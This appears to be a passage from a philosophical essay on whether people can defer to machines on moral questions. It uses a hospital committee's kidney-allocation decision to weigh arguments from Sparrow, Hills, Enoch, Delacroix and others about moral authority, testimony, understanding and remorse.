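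A bigger problem for Winch is that Billy's life depends on the verdict. If Billy has a claim not to be hanged, it is hard to see why that claim should depend on who the captain is. Likewise, if two hospitals had identical pairs of patients and reached opposite verdicts because their committee members had different characters, at least one of the losing patients would have a fair complaint. Winch's view is more plausible when the decision is largely about the agent's own life. Two sisters might rightly make different decisions about donating a kidney to a brother who had treated them both badly.

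Sparrow, who draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, doesn't go as far as Winch. He denies that two people facing the same dilemma can choose differently and be "equally right". He claims that nobody can hand a moral decision over to someone else, and supports this with three stories.

In the first story, Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, he will probably live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. His son Adam, who loves him, has to decide and is torn, so he installs an app that reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give. He follows the advice and sleeps well that night. In the other stories, Brian uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles lets an engineer at a reliable garage decide how to fix his car.

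Brian and Charles seem sensible, while Adam seems shallow. If the engineer turned out to be wrong, Charles could tell himself that he had chosen reasonably. If Adam came to think the app had been wrong about his father, he couldn't comfort himself in the same way, because his remorse would be about what he had done, not the app.

But the stories differ in more than whether the question is moral. Much of what is disturbing about Adam is how easily he sleeps. Suppose he had sat by the bed for a week, talked to his father's oldest friends and argued with the app. Suppose he had then followed its advice because he didn't trust himself to be fair to the three strangers. He would seem much less shallow, even though he would still be relying on a machine.

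Gogoshin's *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (2023) changes the story in a similar way. In her version, an AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide, and time is running out. He considers flipping a coin, but that seems flippant. He realises that he knew his father better than anyone and that Hal knows him best, so he asks Hal, accepting that there is no perfect answer and that the responsibility will be his alone. Gogoshin doesn't think this Adam deserves moral criticism, and she seems to be right.

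But Hal's advice is only as good as Adam's values. If Adam mainly wanted to inherit the house, Hal could predict that too and advise him accordingly. The story therefore shows that a person can rely on a machine responsibly, but not that the machine knows what is right. Gogoshin accepts this, along with Sparrow's general point that ethics is too complex for anyone to assume that machines can be moral.

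Gaita's subtler argument starts from the fact that people criticise moral thinking as sentimental, mean or shallow. Gaita holds that sentimentality is itself a way of being wrong, whereas tiredness in arithmetic is only a cause of mistakes. If a tired clerk gets a sum right, there is nothing wrong with the sum. But suppose a committee member votes for Patient A because she keeps picturing his children at Christmas, and A does have the stronger claim. Gaita would say that she has still misunderstood something about the two men.

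This is a good reason to care about how people reach their moral verdicts, but not to expect a machine's verdicts to be wrong. Sentimentality about children may be less of a danger for a machine than for the member. The kidney committee's position also differs from Adam's, because its members decide about strangers on a hospital's behalf, and a hospital uses a committee partly so that the result won't depend on one person's character.

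### Standing behind an answer

Sparrow doesn't think people should always decide alone. Adam can ask the doctors what his father's life would be like, and anyone can usefully explain expected utility to him. But Sparrow thinks the most valuable moral advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice, such as a woman who once had to decide whether to end her own father's treatment. The life she has led gives her words weight, so a sentence that would be banal on a tea towel can be profound when she says it.

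Sparrow calls this weight moral authority. Part of it comes from a person's history and part from her face, voice and manner, which help others tell whether she is serious. He argues that machines lack the right kind of life and body, so we cannot distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, and neither word applies. A machine could advise Adam only as a book can.

However, a book can contain quite good advice. Gogoshin points out that she might read a moral message on a tea towel, think it over and decide to live by it without knowing anything about who put it there. In the study by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, people often preferred the values of women with relevant experience without knowing whose values they were. This suggests that experience can improve the content of advice as well as give it more weight. If so, a machine could learn some of that content from people who have had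 the experience.

Sparrow also says that a moral adviser's reliability, unlike an engineer's, cannot be calculated. He may be right, since there is no agreed way to score answers to ethical questions. But he believes that dilemmas have right and wrong answers. If they do, one adviser can be right more often than another, even if nobody can measure the difference.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, extend the argument to everything machines produce, moral or not. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action. A speaker who says that the house is on fire commits herself to defending the claim and to acting as if it were true. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who confidently says the same thing but doesn't grab his favourite toy and leave. The child doesn't mean what he says, because he doesn't grasp what it commits him to.

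Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine can't make assertions because nobody can hold it responsible for anything. They compare its output to the squawk of a parrot that says "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as she can infer the temperature from a thermometer, but she is relying on a correlation, and the parrot hasn't told her anything. Before anyone can treat a machine's output as testimony, a person has to vouch for it and answer for it if it is wrong. If Patient B asks why he didn't get the kidney and the committee chair replies that the machine said so, she has made an excuse without justifying the decision.

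This argument applies to mortgage calculators as much as to moral advice, so it can't show that ethics is special. Sparrow and Flenady allow that someone may be entitled to vouch for a machine she doesn't understand if she has watched it for long enough and found it reliable. A hospital can establish that a blood analyser is reliable by comparing its results with another laboratory's, but it can't check moral verdicts this way. The testimony gap is therefore a bigger problem in ethics, but more because of this difficulty in checking than because of responsibility.

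The committee can often avoid the gap by checking the machine's evidence and arguments for itself. If the machine's output cites the nurse's note and includes an argument that the hospital's mistake shouldn't count against Patient B, the members can read the note and judge the argument. If they find it convincing, they can give it to Patient A as their own and answer for it. This wouldn't work if the hospital let the machine allocate every kidney automatically, because someone would then have to answer for decisions that no person had examined.

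### Knowing without understanding

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. Many people would feel uneasy about depending on such an app, even if it were always right, though few are embarrassed to depend on a map. McGrath asked how a moral realist could explain this unease, and Alison Hills has proposed an answer.

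Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, distinguishes knowing that something is right from understanding why it is. She describes understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose that Patient B ought to get the kidney because the hospital's mistake cost him an earlier one. A committee member who understands this can do six things:

1. Follow the explanation when someone else gives it.
2. Explain it in her own words.
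3. Work out from the mistake that B has the stronger claim.
4. Reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as a patient whose offer went to an old telephone number.
5. Give the right reason when she hears only the verdict about B.
6. Do the same in the similar case.

Nobody can give her these abilities just by telling her the verdict, any more than they could teach her to swim by describing it. She could learn that B ought to get the kidney from being told so, but she might then get the next case wrong.

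Hills also thinks that understanding affects the moral worth of an action. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does it only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well and he does the right thing, but she thinks his action lacks moral worth because he isn't responding to what makes it right. The philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees. She thinks acting on moral testimony can be like taking a medicine because a doctor recommends it, which a patient has good reason to do even though she can't explain how the medicine works.

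Howell himself attributes the unease to character. As Hills reports it, he thinks a virtuous person's judgements, feelings and motives fit together, whereas a belief taken from an app may be isolated from the rest of a person's mind. She might know that she ought to help the needy and feel no inclination to do it. Hills replies that people can feel just as little about a judgement they reached themselves, and that accepting a true belief could be the first step towards feelings that match it.

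The case against deference may also rely too heavily on strange examples. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) discusses Sam, who sees a child drowning but doesn't want to ruin his new suit. He can't decide what to do, so he rings a friend, who tells him to save the child. Sam's behaviour is disturbing, but Sliwa thinks this is because he needed to ask, not because he trusted the answer.

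Ordinary cases look different. In one of Sliwa's examples, a couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. In another, Susan can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her. These people ask someone they trust because their own interests or loyalties may be distorting their judgement, or because the other person is better at noticing unfairness. A doctor might ask a colleague to read a friend's X-ray for the same reasons. A committee member who has treated Patient A for ten years might do well to accept a colleague's view of the patient's claim.

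Understanding may be better than mere knowledge, but that isn't a reason to reject the knowledge. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) points out that people wouldn't necessarily understand more if they ignored reliable testimony. Hills herself accepts that some people should do as they are told, because they would fail if they tried to judge for themselves.

The case for deference is stronger when a decision affects other people. In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, and that this duty can require them to defer. Suppose a committee member would choose the right patient in 70% of cases by herself and in 85% if she followed a machine. Over 100 decisions, deciding for herself would send 15 more kidneys to the wrong person. She might learn a lot that way, but her mistakes would harm patients.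 Susan and Michael Anderson similarly argue, in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), that people who gain moral understanding slowly through practice commit offences against others along the way.

This is the best reply to the objection, because a patient who wrongly loses a kidney is equally badly off whether a machine or a thoughtful person made the mistake. But the reply depends on the 85% figure, which nobody knows how to measure. McGrath (2023) helps a little by arguing that even someone sceptical about moral expertise can sensibly defer to another person on a moral question. For example, a member who has just had a furious row with Patient B's son could reasonably defer to almost any colleague who hasn't, because she needs to know only that her own judgement is unreliable that day.

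A machine can also explain its verdicts. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferring to a speaker from cooperating with one, and argues that cooperative testimony can give people moral understanding. A committee member could ask a machine why the mistake matters, suggest a counterexample, and continue until she could do everything on Hills's list. She would need to be careful, since machines can be persuasive when they are wrong. Still, Hills's account counts mainly against an app like Howell's, which only supplies answers.

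Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with moral deference. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects the explanations that appeal to understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy, but still thinks a moderate case against moral testimony succeeds. The puzzle about deference arises only if the testimony is reliable. It therefore shows at most that a person who accepted a machine's right answer might still be missing something, not that the machine would give the wrong one. It also doesn't show that the machine lacks moral understanding, because researchers could test a machine for all six of Hills's abilities.

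### What remorse adds

Sparrow also argues that machines can't be ethical because they can't feel remorse. He thinks a moral decision could matter to a machine as it does to a person only if guilt could blight the machine's life and forgiveness could transform it.

Gaita treats remorse as a way of understanding what one has done. Suppose a committee member skims Patient B's file, misses the nurse's note and votes against him, and he dies six months later. She already knew that carelessness could kill people. But when she reads the note after his death, she seems to grasp something new about what she did to this particular man. The bioethicist Larry Churchill argues more broadly in *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026) that ethics needs emotion, imagination, memory and good habits as well as reasoning, and that a machine with greatly improved logic might still fail to recognise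 an ethical issue.

Remorse might improve the member's later judgements, for instance by making her read files more carefully or give more weight to the hospital's own mistakes. If so, a machine that can't feel remorse might judge worse than she does, and researchers could look for the difference in its answers. Or remorse might deepen her understanding without changing any verdict she would ever give. The machine's verdicts could then be as good as hers, although she would have something valuable that it lacked.

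Gogoshin suggests that remorse may depend on empathy, and that empathy may be the source of people's moral knowledge and motivation. But a machine might detect what matters in another way. Remorse can also mislead. A surgeon tormented for years by remorse over a death nobody could have prevented may become too cautious to help patients who need a risky operation.

Sparrow's argument that machines can't feel remorse comes from Wittgenstein's discussion of how people know about each other's minds. Sparrow and Flenady explain that we tell remorse from mere irritation at the consequences by looking at someone's face and listening to her voice. They ask what it would mean to say that something shaped like a filing cabinet felt remorse, and how anyone could tell whether it did.

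People can feel remorse without showing it. A man whose illness has paralysed his face and body may bitterly regret how he treated his wife. Sparrow could reply that we understand this only because the man belongs to a species whose faces normally express such feelings. Even so, the man's remorse seems to depend on his own mind, not on what other people's faces can do. Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that this part of their case is controversial. Their argument about testimony needs only the more widely held view that machines can't be responsible for what they do.

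### Losing the ability to decide

The objections above concern a single decision, but Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, worries about what would happen to people who relied on machines for many years. She compares the capacity for moral reflection to a muscle that wastes away without exercise. Because people are lazy, she argues, they might enjoy a "moral holiday", a phrase she takes from William James, for so long that they could no longer end it. They would then be unable to question their own practices or imagine better ones.

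Delacroix is responding to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he suggests that a superintelligence might understand moral rightness better than people do. She contrasts the view that the question of how people should live has a final answer, which a clever enough machine might find, with her own view that ethics is always a work in progress. In her view, human nature changes as people learn to live together, and each person's attempts to work out how people should live help to form the norms that others start from.

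How harmful it would be to lose moral skills depends partly on whether ethics has a final answer. If it does and a machine has found it, people who stopped thinking about ethics would lose understanding, but they could still live by the right principles. If ethics is unfinished, they would also have stopped doing the work that produces better answers. Delacroix also doubts that a machine could simply learn from people's behaviour. A system that infers values from what most people do is likely to reinforce existing practice and miss the significance of the few who disobey an unjust law.

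Delacroix doesn't think machines could take over the work either. Human habits are anchored in the body, so breaking one can be painful or disorienting, and this is why a surprising encounter can change someone's whole outlook. She thinks a machine would revise its moral views without this kind of struggle. Its views might then drift so far from people's that the machine and people could no longer understand each other. This is speculative, since it assumes that views that change in different ways will end up different. If it did happen, people would have no good way to tell whether the machine had made progress or gone wrong.

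Adam Poulsen, a co-author of the reply, compares the fear of losing moral skills to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful. He says that nobody has shown that Socrates was right, and that people will keep using moral reasoning as long as they deal with each other.

That is reassuring about family life and friendship, where people get plenty of practice, but less so about kidney allocation, because people don't practise choosing between two dying strangers in everyday life. A committee that approved a machine's recommendations for ten years might become bad at noticing wrong ones, and the hospital would then have lost its main safeguard. Neither Delacroix nor Poulsen offers evidence about whether this would happen. A hospital could collect some by having members decide every tenth case before seeing the machine's answer, and by giving them practice cases with deliberate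 mistakes in the machine's reasoning.

Delacroix wants designers to build systems that support human decisions and regularly jolt people out of their moral torpor, rather than have people avoid machines altogether. For example, a system could show the committee the best argument for the patient they were about to reject and leave them to answer it. This might slow the committee down and would sometimes lead it to a worse choice than the machine would have made. Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how much better the machine is, and on how soon the committee will face a case that the machine gets wrong.

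### How much of ethics Bostrom's conditional covers

Someone who thinks that ethics consists largely of facing one's own decisions, answering for them and feeling remorse when they go wrong can still accept Bostrom's conditional and add that ethics is a cognitive pursuit only to a small extent. To refute the conditional, she would have to show that a superintelligence would be no better than people even at moral questions that reasoning and evidence can answer. Sparrow comes closest to this when he denies that ethical expertise exists. But his main reason is that advice gets its weight from the person who gives it, and even if that is true, some advisers could still be right more often than others.

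The conditional also still applies to more of ethics than the objection may suggest, because some of what critics say puzzle-solving leaves out is cognitive. Understanding why Patient B has the stronger claim is one example, even though nobody can gain that understanding by copying an answer. A superintelligence might understand this better than any committee member, and might also be better at helping the members understand it. Taking responsibility for the decision is different, because being more intelligent doesn't make a member better at it, and nobody else can do it for her.

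This matters more for some decisions than for others. For a woman deciding whether to give a kidney to the brother who treated her badly, the correct answer, if there is one, may be a small part of what she needs. She also has to be able to live with her choice and with him. The two patients in the hospital are strangers to the committee, and whether they live depends mainly on whether it chooses correctly. They also deserve an explanation from someone who will answer for the choice, but a committee member can give one after checking a machine's reasoning and accepting it as her own.
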